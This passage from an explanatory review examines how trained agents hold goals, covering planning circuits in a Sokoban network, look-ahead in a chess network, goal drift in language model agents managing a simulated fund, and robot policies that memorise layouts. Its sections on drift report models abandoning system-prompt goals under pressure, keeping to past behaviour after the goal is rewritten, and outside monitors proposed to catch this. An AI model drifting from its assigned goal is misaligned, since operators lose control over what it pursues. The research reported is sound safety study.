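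The low figure for the agent's direction may be compatible with Bush and colleagues' results. A follow-up study found that the states encoding the agent's own path affect its moves only when it is not pushing a box, and the tests included both kinds of step. The probes also picked up states that accompanied the plan but weren't part of it, which made edits based on the probes less precise.

### Walking in circles to gain time

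The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues found that these circles give the network extra computing time. Most begin within the first five steps of a level, when a careless push could make the level impossible to solve. They also tend to begin when the plan is poor. On a scale where 100% is a perfect match with the agent's later moves, plans at the start of a circle scored 51%, compared with 68% at the same point in other runs. The plans improved faster during the circles than at other times.

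If the agent circles to gain time, waiting should work just as well. When the researchers made the agent wait for six steps at the start, about three-quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced each circle with a wait of the same length, the agent then made the same moves as it had after circling for at least 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels. They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty, the more the agents stood still instead of walking in circles.

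These results fit a network that builds its plan gradually and acts better when it has more time to plan. They don't show that the network estimates how good its plan is, since it could have learned to delay when a level has features that usually make planning slow.

### How the Sokoban network builds a plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism by reading the network's channels and weights directly. They identified 59 of its 96 channels as path channels, which encode future movements. If a channel for "down" is strongly active at a square, a box on that square will later move down. Some channels hold the next few moves and others hold later ones, so the network can store two plans that use the same square at different times.

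The network builds a route in the following way:

1. It detects boxes, targets and the agent on the board, and activates short pieces of path next to them.
2. Small patterns of weights, which the researchers call plan-extension kernels, lengthen each piece by a square at a time. Some extend it forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. They favour straight lines over turns.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The same kernels carry these values back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another route can take over.
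4. If two routes leave a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one soon wins.

The researchers tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights connecting "down" with "right", both routes stayed active. The network had trained only on 10×10 boards (including the walls), but it solved a 40×40 level after they made the plan-extension kernels 1.4 times stronger. They found the same kernels and competition between routes in four other networks they had trained independently.

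The kernels encode which square a move leads to, and the negative values mark moves that walls block. So this network learned part of a world model, although nothing in its design required one.

The plan clearly passes the tests for being present and used. It also lasts as long as the agent needs it, and each piece disappears once the agent has carried it out. But a plan specifies how to get somewhere, and the network could hold one without a stored goal that someone could replace. A few other channels represent where the boxes should go, mostly by marking the targets visible on the board. Like the cheese channels, they encode where something is, and the weights make the network build paths towards it. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change which target the agent would fill next, and succeeded in only about 5% of cases. Their probe for the next target was fairly inaccurate,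 so the failure doesn't show that the agent lacks an editable state representing that target.

### Does the network have a standard for judging plans?

Taufeeque and colleagues argued in 2025 that their network is a mesa-optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues' term for a trained network that itself searches for ways to meet an objective. They compare the activations in the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Targets produce positive values and obstacles produce negative ones. These values spread along paths, and the network chooses the path with the higher value.

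The comparison with a value function fits badly in one respect, because the path channels don't record length. The training reward penalises every step, so a value function should rate a short path above a long one. The network usually takes the shorter path because that path's two halves meet sooner and then suppress the alternative. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

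This seems to be good evidence for search but weaker evidence for a stored standard. The preference for short paths comes from how the paths grow, and the agent has no separate length score that an engineer could change to make it prefer long ones. A path's strength affects whether the network uses it, but that strength also represents the path, so it is hard to replace the standard without disturbing the plan. In PlaNet, by contrast, an engineer could swap the reward model without changing the rest.

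In the earlier study, the same group searched for a representation of how good each plan was and did not find one. They concluded with low confidence that the network did not choose between plans by comparing their predicted values. The 2025 study did find competing paths. Whether that makes the network a mesa-optimiser depends on how explicit an objective has to be, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition does not specify.

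### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes a single position and gives a probability for each legal move, and it plays well even without the search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network by itself to find out whether it internally looks ahead to future moves or relies only on features of the current position.

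The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In a typical puzzle, the player sacrifices a piece, the opponent takes it, and the player then delivers checkmate. The network holds separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed each position slightly, such as by removing a piece, and ran the network on the changed version. They then copied the resulting activations, one square at a time, into the network as it worked on the original position. If a square's activations mattered, replacing them would make the network less confident in the right move.

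The square where the player would move two turns ahead mattered unusually strongly. In one of the later layers, changing the network's representation of this square lowered the odds of the right first move enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Another component passes information from this square to the square of the first move. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting a single number in that component to zero lowered the odds enough to take a probability of 50% down to 18% or less. A probe identified the move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

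Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle, so they couldn't tell whether the network compared alternatives. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) reports that the network considers several lines and, in some positions, processes information about the board up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

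But the network may not play a winning line even when it finds one. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer favoured the winning move but the final output did not. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles" and repeated the earlier tests on them. They still found signs of look-ahead, and a probe could predict the later move with up to 79% accuracy.

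In most forgotten puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in about two-thirds the network plays a quiet move instead. Its later layers give more weight to protecting the king and avoiding threats. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations near the end of the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 72% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment led it to solve 519 that it had missed before and miss 129 that it had solved. The preference for safety therefore seems to override the look-ahead, though the researchers can't say exactly how the network implements it.

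The chess network does contain an explicit standard, because its designers gave it a second output that estimates the chance of winning from a position. Researchers gave the network the positions that followed the winning move and its own chosen move. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, this output rated the position after the winning move higher. But when the network chooses a move by itself, it receives only the current position and doesn't make this comparison. The complete program makes such comparisons as part of its search, and with enough search it finds the winning moves.

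An engineer who had found only the winning-chance estimate or the look-ahead would therefore have predicted the wrong move in these positions. To predict the right one, she would also have needed to know how strongly each influences the final choice.

### Plans and run-time feedback

All these networks receive new observations as they act, so finding a plan or a target inside them does not rule out run-time feedback. The maze network locates the cheese again from every image. The chess network receives each position separately, so it must recompute the rest of its line after the opponent replies.

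The Sokoban network is different because it has a memory, and there is evidence that it relies on the plan stored there. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute them from the latest board. A controller that needed only the current observation would have lost very little, but the network's success rate dropped by 58%. Erasing the other channels reduced it by only about 10%. Part of that difference arose because there were more path channels, but when the researchers erased equal numbers of each kind, the drop for path channels was still 41%.

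But the network can change its plan while carrying it out. When researchers in the 2024 study forced it onto a worse plan and then stopped interfering, it usually found a better one and followed that. Bush and colleagues also showed examples of the network changing its routes when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. In this way, it resembles the drone whose planner keeps revising the path that its flight controller follows.

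To measure how much the Sokoban network depends on its stored plan and how much on new observations, a researcher could let it finish planning, then keep showing it the board from that moment while it moves. If it still pushed the boxes to their targets, the stored plan would be enough alone. If it failed only after something unexpected moved a box, that would show that new observations normally help it correct for such changes.

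## What keeps language model agents on their goals?

The Sokoban network learned from reward alone what to do with boxes, and no instruction tells it the aim of the game. A language model agent usually gets its goal in words. A developer might write, "Fix the failing test, but change only the files in this folder." The software that runs the agent puts this sentence into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, describe what follows as a loop:

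aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ), cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, aₜ, oₜ).

At step t, the model reads the context cₜ and picks an action aₜ, such as a command that runs the test. The software carries out the command and adds the action and its result, oₜ, to the context. The model then rereads the context, including the original instruction, and picks its next action. Its weights don't change during the task.

This loop has the parts of a feedback controller, since the instruction can serve as the reference value and the results as measurements. A thermostat's dial is separate from its sensor, but a language model receives its instruction, the results and the record of its own actions as one long text, so it has to work out which sentences set the target. Because it learned to write by predicting how texts continue, a long record of one kind of action may also lead it to produce more of the same, regardless of the instruction.

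The target may therefore be in the context, the weights, or both. If it is in the context, editing the instruction should redirect the agent, but a preference that training put into the weights would remain after the edit. The coding agent might obey the rule about the folder because its weights make it treat a developer's instructions as binding, and still tidy other code because tidy code earned reward in training.

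An agent with the right target can still fail if it ignores the results of its actions. Wang and colleagues call it "feedback blindness" when a model repeats its old plan without considering what its last command returned.

### What a language model encodes as it crosses a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a representation of the target inside GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model saw a grid drawn in text, with letters marking its own position and the goal, and replied with a move. At every step it received the instructions and the current grid again, with no record of its earlier moves, so it could recover from a bad move just by solving the new position.

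The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide. In the smallest grids, 97% of the agent's moves were on a shortest path to the goal, compared with 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. So this agent had no general tendency to head for one corner, unlike the cheese-seeking network.

The researchers recorded the model's activations just before and just after it wrote out its reasoning, which it does before answering, and trained probes on them to identify what was on each square. A linear probe was right for only 39% of squares in 11×11 grids, while a small neural network was right for 76%. The neural network can do some of the computation itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the information is in a form the model could easily use. Even on the largest grids, its predicted positions for the agent and the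 goal were off by less than two squares on average, but it was much worse at finding walls.

After the reasoning, the accuracy of these decoded maps fell from about 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy at predicting the agent's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activations from representing the general layout towards representing the immediate choice. The model can also reread what it has written, so it may have less need to keep the layout or a long plan in the recorded activations.

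The evidence for longer plans is weak. The best probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be right in 0.1% of cases, but a probe could easily beat that, for example by guessing that the path runs straight. The probes on the Sokoban network were far more accurate, even for moves much further ahead.

The researchers also checked whether the agent's mistakes made sense on its decoded map. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the decoded one. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This may be true, but overall the real grid matched the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did, about 87% against 82.5%. The agent also had the real grid in its context, and the probes don't show that it used the decoded map to choose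 its moves.

To find out, the researchers would have had to redirect the agent by changing the map inside the model. They tried a preliminary version of this by running the model on two grids that differed in the position of the goal or the agent, and copying activations from one run into the other. Copying them at a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying them at every layer always did, but that is close to giving the model the other grid to read, so it is little help in locating the target within the model. The study therefore shows that the model contains information about the goal, but does not identify an internal state that the agent uses as its target.

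Another experiment suggests that the written goal is not the only influence on the agent's moves. When the agent needed a key to open a door on its way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, which was now useless, the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of its moves were not on a shortest path, and 75% of those went towards the key. The agent still reached the goal in 99% of runs. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time.

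Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, in which case the pull toward keys would come from the weights. But the prompt for these grids also explained what keys do and told the agent to fetch one before opening a door, so the pull may have come partly from the context. Deleting that explanation, or replacing the key with a symbol that has no such associations, would help separate the two sources.

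A model of this size is useful because researchers can examine its internals and run it thousands of times. It is enough to show that a language model can reach a written goal while holding a rough map of where the goal is, but it can't show how models many times larger stay on task for hours. In a harder version, where fog hid most of the grid and the context included the agent's history, the model ran into walls and returned to dead ends it had already seen. The much stronger GPT-5.1-Thinking also returned to known dead ends. Both models reasoned almost entirely about their current position and hardly at all about their past moves.

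### Drifting away from a written goal

Longer tasks give the agent more chances to lose its goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this with a simulated investment fund. The developer's standing instructions, given in the system prompt, were either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies the agent invested in. Each quarter the agent received a budget, bought and sold stocks, and read news and emails. Some of these included pressure towards the other aim, such as complaints about poor returns, but none included an order to change its goal.

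The researchers measured drift by comparing each run with one that had no such pressure. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2. They tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and two of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the prompt only stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Telling agents the goal was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case.

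While designing the tests, the researchers noticed informally that pressure worked best when it appealed to the agent's helpfulness, such as by describing pension funds that needed better returns. Blunt demands worked less well. Because developers train these models to be helpful, this is consistent with the written goal competing with preferences in the weights.

In another version of the test, the agent had instructions to pursue profit for a while as a means to its real goal of cutting emissions, and then to switch back. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, but it sometimes failed to sell all the ones it held. The agents generally drifted more by keeping unsuitable stocks than by buying new ones. An agent can choose each new purchase correctly without checking its whole portfolio against the goal, but it needs that check to correct earlier purchases.

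Arike and colleagues investigated why longer first phases caused more drift. The amount of text between the goal and the current step does not seem to be the main cause, because most of the drift disappeared when they replaced the first phase with one meaningless token repeated to the same length. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, agents increasingly failed at the task as the number of such replies grew, which suggests that they were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour. The researchers call the evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

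### Can an agent correct someone else's drift?

By March 2026 the original test had become too easy for newer models. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave these models the goal of maximising profit and put them under pressure for 30 steps. The models showed almost no drift, except for the older GPT-4o mini, which was included for comparison.

This result doesn't show that the models correct errors, since an agent that buys the right stocks at the first step can stay on target by repeating itself. To test for correction, the agent has to start off target. Menon and colleagues did this by letting GPT-4o mini run the fund until it had drifted, then giving its transcript and portfolio to a stronger model. They measured drift by how the money was invested at each step, so an agent could bring its drift back to zero by selling the wrong stocks and buying the right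 ones.

| Test | Models that reliably followed the system prompt |
|---|---|
| 30 steps of pressure from a clean start | All the newer models |
| Takeover after GPT-4o mini drifted under pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 steps | GPT-5.1 |
| Goal in the system prompt rewritten after 15 steps | GPT and Gemini models, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning |

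Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally made the inherited drift worse. Other models named the right goal but didn't return to it. After the 32-step takeover, most models applied the goal to new purchases, spending each new budget on profitable stocks, but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

Unclear instructions may explain some of this. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt included an explicit instruction to use the entire budget, including the money in stocks the agent already held. But the prompt in the takeover tests also included this instruction, and most models still failed after the longer takeover.

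In the takeover, the new agent inherits both a bad portfolio and many examples of bad decisions. Giving the same portfolio to an agent with a clean transcript would separate the two effects. If that agent sold the wrong stocks, the bad examples would explain the failure, and if it kept them, the agent would be poor at correcting old errors. The models recovered much better in a second setting, where they had to rank emergency room patients by whether they had insurance. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. A correct new ranking also removes earlier mistakes at once, without a separate step like selling old stocks.

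The test in the last row of the table comes closest to turning a thermostat's dial. Each model first pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to minimising emissions, without announcing the change in the conversation. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately, but Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. Past actions influenced these two models more than the new goal in the system prompt did.

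Which instruction a model treats as its goal also depends on its training. When the system prompt set profit as the goal and a user asked for lower emissions, the two GPT-5 models followed the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models usually followed the user. Yet the Gemini models had readily switched goals when someone edited the system prompt. So an engineer can't assume that a model will stick to a new system prompt when a user disagrees just because it obeys that prompt otherwise. All the models in these tests came out in 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recover better.

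### Does drift settle down?

Drift need not keep growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, propose that it approaches a stable level, which designers can lower by reminding the model of its goal. They compare the model under test with a reference model, GPT-4.1, that sees the same conversation. At each turn t, they calculate Dₜ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for what to write next. It is zero if the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Their equation for its change is

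Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ.

Here g is the systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. To estimate g, they fit a straight line, g(D) = a + bD. If b is negative, drift tends to grow when it is below D* = −a/b, where g is zero, and shrink when it is above.

For example, let a = 6 and b = −0.5, and ignore the random variation. The balance is then at 12. Divergence that starts at 0 rises to 6, then 9, then 10.5, halving its distance from 12 at every turn. If a single reminder lowers the divergence from 12 to 8, it climbs back through 10 and 11, so the effect is only temporary. If a reminder takes off 2 at every turn, the balance moves to (6 − 2)/0.5 = 8. As with the proportional heater, there is no integral action to remove the remaining error.

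Dongre and colleagues tested this in two settings. In one, a model had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pushed it to be more conversational. In the other, models played customers who wanted to book a flight or exchange a purchase. Divergence varied from turn to turn but didn't keep rising. With reminders at turns four and seven, the simulated customers' average divergence fell by 6% to 12%. Another language model scored how well they kept to their goals, and their average scores rose from 2.7–2.9 out of 5 to 3.3–3.4.

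The evidence for a force that pulls the model back is weaker. Dongre and colleagues take their negative values of b as a sign of one, but rolls of a fair die would also give a negative b. The next roll is usually lower after a six and higher after a one. After a roll of D, the average change is 3.5 − D, so b is −1 and the balance is at 3.5, although nothing pulls the die towards it. For Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B, the fitted b was −1.05, close to the −1 expected if the divergence at each turn were unrelated to the divergence at the turn before.

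For the smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, b was −2.44. Taken literally, this means that a divergence 1 above the balance is followed by one 1.44 below it, then one about 2.1 above it, with the swings growing every turn. More likely, the estimate is poor because the rewriting task lasted only eight turns. The estimated effect of reminders was also inconsistent, with the balance falling from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but rising from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one.

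A model can also diverge from GPT-4.1 by phrasing things differently while pursuing the same goal. The study is therefore decent evidence that divergence doesn't have to keep growing over a short conversation and that reminders help a little. It doesn't show that language models contain anything that actively holds them to a goal.

The reminders in these tests arrived at fixed turns, whether or not the model had drifted from its goal. Wang and colleagues recommend repeating the original task in the context from time to time and adding monitors that detect when an agent is leaving its task and make it plan again. Such a monitor would provide feedback control from outside the model, but it would need a reliable measure of drift to avoid steering the agent in the wrong direction.

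### Consistent errors and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing something unintended or by behaving erratically. They run the same model on the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance measures how much the results scatter around their average. Suppose a robot is meant to stop at a mark, but stops 1 metre past it on half its runs and 3 metres past it on the other half. Its average is 2 metres past, so the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1 and the error, which is their sum, is 5. A second robot stops 1 metre short on half its runs and 3 metres past on the rest. Its error is also 5, but the squared bias is 1 and the variance is 4. The study calls variance as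 a share of error "error-incoherence", which is 20% for the first robot and 80% for the second.

A controller with a misleading sensor makes mostly consistent errors, like the first robot. If an agent doesn't correct the small random deviations that build up as it acts, its final results will scatter. The measure can therefore provide some evidence about run-time feedback, although many of the tests were multiple-choice questions in which the model took no actions.

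The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, which could explain this, so for the science and programming tasks the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same problem. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors varied more.

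Model size had a less uniform effect. On easy general-knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the share of error due to variance stayed the same or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as the networks got larger, but bias fell faster. The researchers interpret this to mean that the networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to follow it reliably over many steps.

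Averaging several attempts reduces variance without affecting bias. With four attempts, the second robot's variance would fall from 4 to 1, and its error-incoherence from 80% to 50%. For o4-mini on the science questions, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, as expected from theory. But an agent that has deleted a file or sent an email usually can't go back and average several attempts, so it has to notice and correct errors as it goes.

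Hägele and colleagues offer a general reason to expect erratic failures. In their view, language models are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers" before reinforcement learning. A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines its next state, or the probabilities of its next states, as the context does in the agent's loop. An optimiser is a dynamical system that pushes towards a fixed objective. The researchers argue that optimisers are a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems, so developers shouldn't expect a model to become one without considerable effort.

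The first part usefully corrects the assumption that a capable model must have a single objective. But a heated room with a thermostat is also a dynamical system, and it reliably moves towards its target. The argument from rarity also has the weakness Belrose and Pope found in counting possible goals, which is that training doesn't pick systems at random. Systems that write grammatical English are a tiny fraction of all dynamical systems too, yet training routinely produces them. We need experiments to find out how hard it is to train a model to optimise.

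The study drew criticism within days. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the study switches between a technical and an ordinary meaning of "incoherence", and that its conclusions about future AI don't follow from its results. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which sorts questions by how long the models reasoned, is not enough to establish the conclusion. The comparison of longer and shorter attempts at the same problem partly answers this objection, but it can't show that long reasoning causes scattered errors, since a model that has gone wrong may reason for longer as a result. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

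A reader commenting on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* asks how agents could be getting less coherent when the industry is competing to keep them coherent over ever longer tasks. Both can happen, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance. If squared bias falls from 8 to 0.2 and variance from 2 to 0.8, error-incoherence rises from 20% to 80%, even though the model's results are less scattered and its total error is a tenth of what it was.

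The measure can also count steady pursuit of a wrong goal as incoherence. In Menon and colleagues' test with the rewritten prompt, nearly every run followed one goal or the other throughout. Suppose an agent puts all its money into the right stocks in four runs out of five and all of it into the wrong ones in the fifth. If its error in a run is the fraction of money in the wrong stocks, its average error is 0.2. The squared bias is then 0.04, the variance is 0.16, and error-incoherence is 80%. Hägele and colleagues expect failures with high error-incoherence to look like industrial accidents, but this agent competently pursued the wrong goal in every failed run. To tell such an agent from an erratic one, a researcher would have to check whether the actions within each failed run serve a common aim.

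## How does each kind of policy handle new settings, and which does training favour?

An agent's failures are easier to interpret if someone has predicted them. Suppose three robots learned to reach food in the same room. They always started in the same corner, with the food six squares east and four squares north of that corner and a lamp hanging above the food.

The map robot stores the food's coordinates and plans a route to them. It works out its position by measuring its distance from the outer walls with a laser, and it replans after every step. The light-seeking robot has no map and turns towards the lamp at each step. The replay robot repeats the moves that worked in training, six steps east and then four north, without using its sensors.

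In training, all three reach the food every time. After training, someone changes the room:

| Change | Map robot | Light-seeking robot | Replay robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A push moves the robot one square north | Reaches the food | Reaches the food | Stops one square north of the food |
| Food and lamp move together | Goes to the old place | Reaches the food | Goes to the old place |
| The lamp moves alone | Reaches the food | Stops under the lamp | Reaches the food |
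| A long wall blocks the direct way, with the lamp visible above it | Goes round the wall | Gets stuck against the wall | Runs into the wall and ends in the wrong place |
| The lamp goes dark | Reaches the food | Has nothing to steer by | Reaches the food |

Babcock and McShea treat persistence, such as recovering from a push, as a sign of goal-directedness. The replay robot doesn't recover from a push, but the map robot and the light-seeking robot both do, so we can't tell from a push whether a robot stores its target or only corrects its course.

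The detour and the dark lamp do separate those two. Getting round the wall requires moving away from the lamp for a while, which the light-seeking rule never makes a robot do. Success in the dark isn't enough to establish a stored target either, because the replay robot never used the lamp and also reaches the food. Combining the dark lamp with a push is more informative, because the dark stops the light-seeking robot, the push stops the replay robot, and only the map robot still reaches the food.

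These predictions depend on details of the design. If the light-seeking robot also had a rule to follow any wall it bumped into until the way to the lamp was clear, it would get round many walls without a map, as Kennaway's walking robot gets round hills without one. If the map robot tracked its position by counting its steps and didn't notice the push, it would stop one square from the food, like the replay robot. It would also get round the wall only if it detected the wall and added it to its map.

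### Storing a place or a description

The map robot goes to the wrong place when the food and lamp move together because its target is a place. Another robot could store a description, such as "the food", and use its camera to find whatever fits. This robot would follow the food to a new place as long as the camera could see it. But if someone left the food where it was and put wax fruit nearer to the robot, the robot might go to the wax fruit, which the map robot would ignore.

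The description robot could also fail the dark-lamp test. If the lamp is the only light in the room, the robot can't see the food once the lamp is off, so it gets lost like the light-seeking robot even though it has a stored goal. An experimenter would need to leave another light on to tell the two robots apart.

One network can combine both kinds of target, as the maze network seemed to do with the cheese and the top-right corner. Language model agents usually receive descriptions of their targets, such as "the failing test". If someone moves the test to another folder, the agent can search for it, but it may find a different test that also fails.

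### Robot arms that reach for the old place

Some robot policies behave much like the replay robot or the map robot when objects move. Vision-language-action models are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and many score above 90%. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in object positions too small to see.

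The researchers made larger changes. In one task, the arm had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed on air. Replacing the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" hardly changed the movement.

The researchers also moved the target objects by measured distances. Two of the models, OpenVLA and pi0, stopped succeeding once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual position. A third, pi0.5, which is a stronger model with more varied training data, had some success up to about 0.4 units. In one group of tasks with moved objects, pi0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while the other two never did.

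Zhou and colleagues blame memorised action sequences and memorised layouts, but these are different mechanisms. An arm that replays a sequence is like the replay robot, whereas an arm that steers to a remembered location is like the map robot. Both reach for the old place when someone moves the bottle. A researcher could distinguish them by pushing the arm off course midway through its reach. An arm that steers to a remembered location should still arrive there, while one that replays its movements should miss by about the size of the push. The models receive a new image at every step, so they could use feedback to correct the arm's position while ignoring where the bottle is.

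Other changes are poor tests of memorisation. A model that ignores its instruction will look robust when the instruction is reworded. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of the models' apparent stability to this kind of overfitting. But they also report that small changes in wording sometimes caused severe failures, so the models can't have ignored their instructions in every task.

In another test, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both. Memorised fragments would explain this failure, but a model that steered well towards each target could also fail if it had never learned to move on to the next one.

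*LIBERO-MOR* (2026), another robustness benchmark, compares each policy's results under disturbance with its own results in normal conditions, which helps separate fragile policies from those that were weak to begin with. The three models in *LIBERO-PRO* date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones with more varied training may do better. But the *LIBERO-PRO* results show that a policy can score highly on familiar tasks while barely correcting for where the target is. On those tasks, a policy that looked for the bottle would have scored hardly any higher than one that had memorised its position.

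### When is it better to predict or to react?

Training can favour a mechanism because it earns more reward in the training situations or because the network can learn it more easily. Ball-catching is a useful case for working out when the rewards differ. A fielder can predict where the ball will land and run there, or follow a simple rule for reacting to the ball's image, such as running so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed.

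Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016), in *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, derived both kinds of behaviour from one problem. Their simulated catcher chooses how hard to run, in which direction, and where to look. It runs more slowly backwards than forwards, and its estimate of the ball's position gets worse when the ball is away from the centre of its view. It tries to minimise

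cost = w₀ × (final distance from the ball)² + w₁ × (final uncertainty) + w₂ × (uncertainty along the way) + effort,

where the weights w₀, w₁ and w₂ set how much each part matters. At every step, the catcher uses a model of the ball's flight to plan all its remaining movements. It carries out the first one, looks again if it is facing the ball, and makes a new plan.

When the catcher started close enough to watch the ball throughout, its behaviour matched four rules that other researchers had proposed as alternatives to prediction. For example, the tangent of the ball's angle above the horizon rose at a constant rate, and the direction from the catcher to the ball stayed constant to within about 5 degrees. The rules fitted the catcher about as closely as they fitted people in experiments. So a fielder's path can fit a simple rule even if the fielder is predicting and planning.

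The researchers then sent the ball over the catcher's head, too far for the catcher to reach in time by running backwards. The catcher turned its back on the ball, sprinted, and turned round again near the landing place, a run that none of the four rules described.

How often the catcher looked back depended on two ratios. One compares the random disturbances to the ball's flight with the errors in the catcher's observations. The other compares its reaction time with the length of the flight. An outfielder with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and a ball in the air for 3 seconds has a ratio of about 0.07, but the player behind the batter may have only a fraction of a second in total. For the ball over the catcher's head, the results were roughly as follows:

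| | Short reaction time | Long reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictable flight** | Turns to the ball as soon as it can and watches it to the end | Runs to the predicted place without looking back |
| **Unpredictable flight** | Alternates between running and looking | Misses the ball |

If the catcher starts closer, so that it needn't turn away, a short reaction time and an unpredictable flight lead to purely reactive behaviour.

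A simplified calculation shows why unpredictability matters. Suppose gusts shift the landing place at random, adding 1 square metre of variance per second of flight. A fielder who watches a 3-second flight for one second and then runs to the predicted place faces 2 more seconds of gusts, so her typical error is √2 ≈ 1.4 metres. If she keeps watching and can respond to everything except the last 0.2 seconds of gusts, her typical error is √0.2 ≈ 0.45 metres. In much calmer air, with a variance of 0.01 square metres per second, the errors are about 14 and 4.5 centimetres. She could catch the ball either way, so she loses little by turning her back on the ball to run faster.

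Belousov and colleagues present this as a unifying explanation of the two theories. It unifies the behaviour but doesn't show which mechanism people use. Their catcher always plans with a model, even when its movements look purely reactive. The researchers also computed its behaviour directly instead of training a network, so they didn't test what training would produce.

The results suggest that if every ball in training is easy to watch, a network that learns only the reactive rule should earn about as much reward as one that predicts the landing place, so training would do little to favour prediction. Adding balls that fly overhead would make prediction more useful. But a network might instead learn a simple extra rule, such as "if the image rises too fast, turn and sprint for two seconds", and researchers would need to test it on unfamiliar flights to tell which it had learned.

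### Can an agent learn when to predict?

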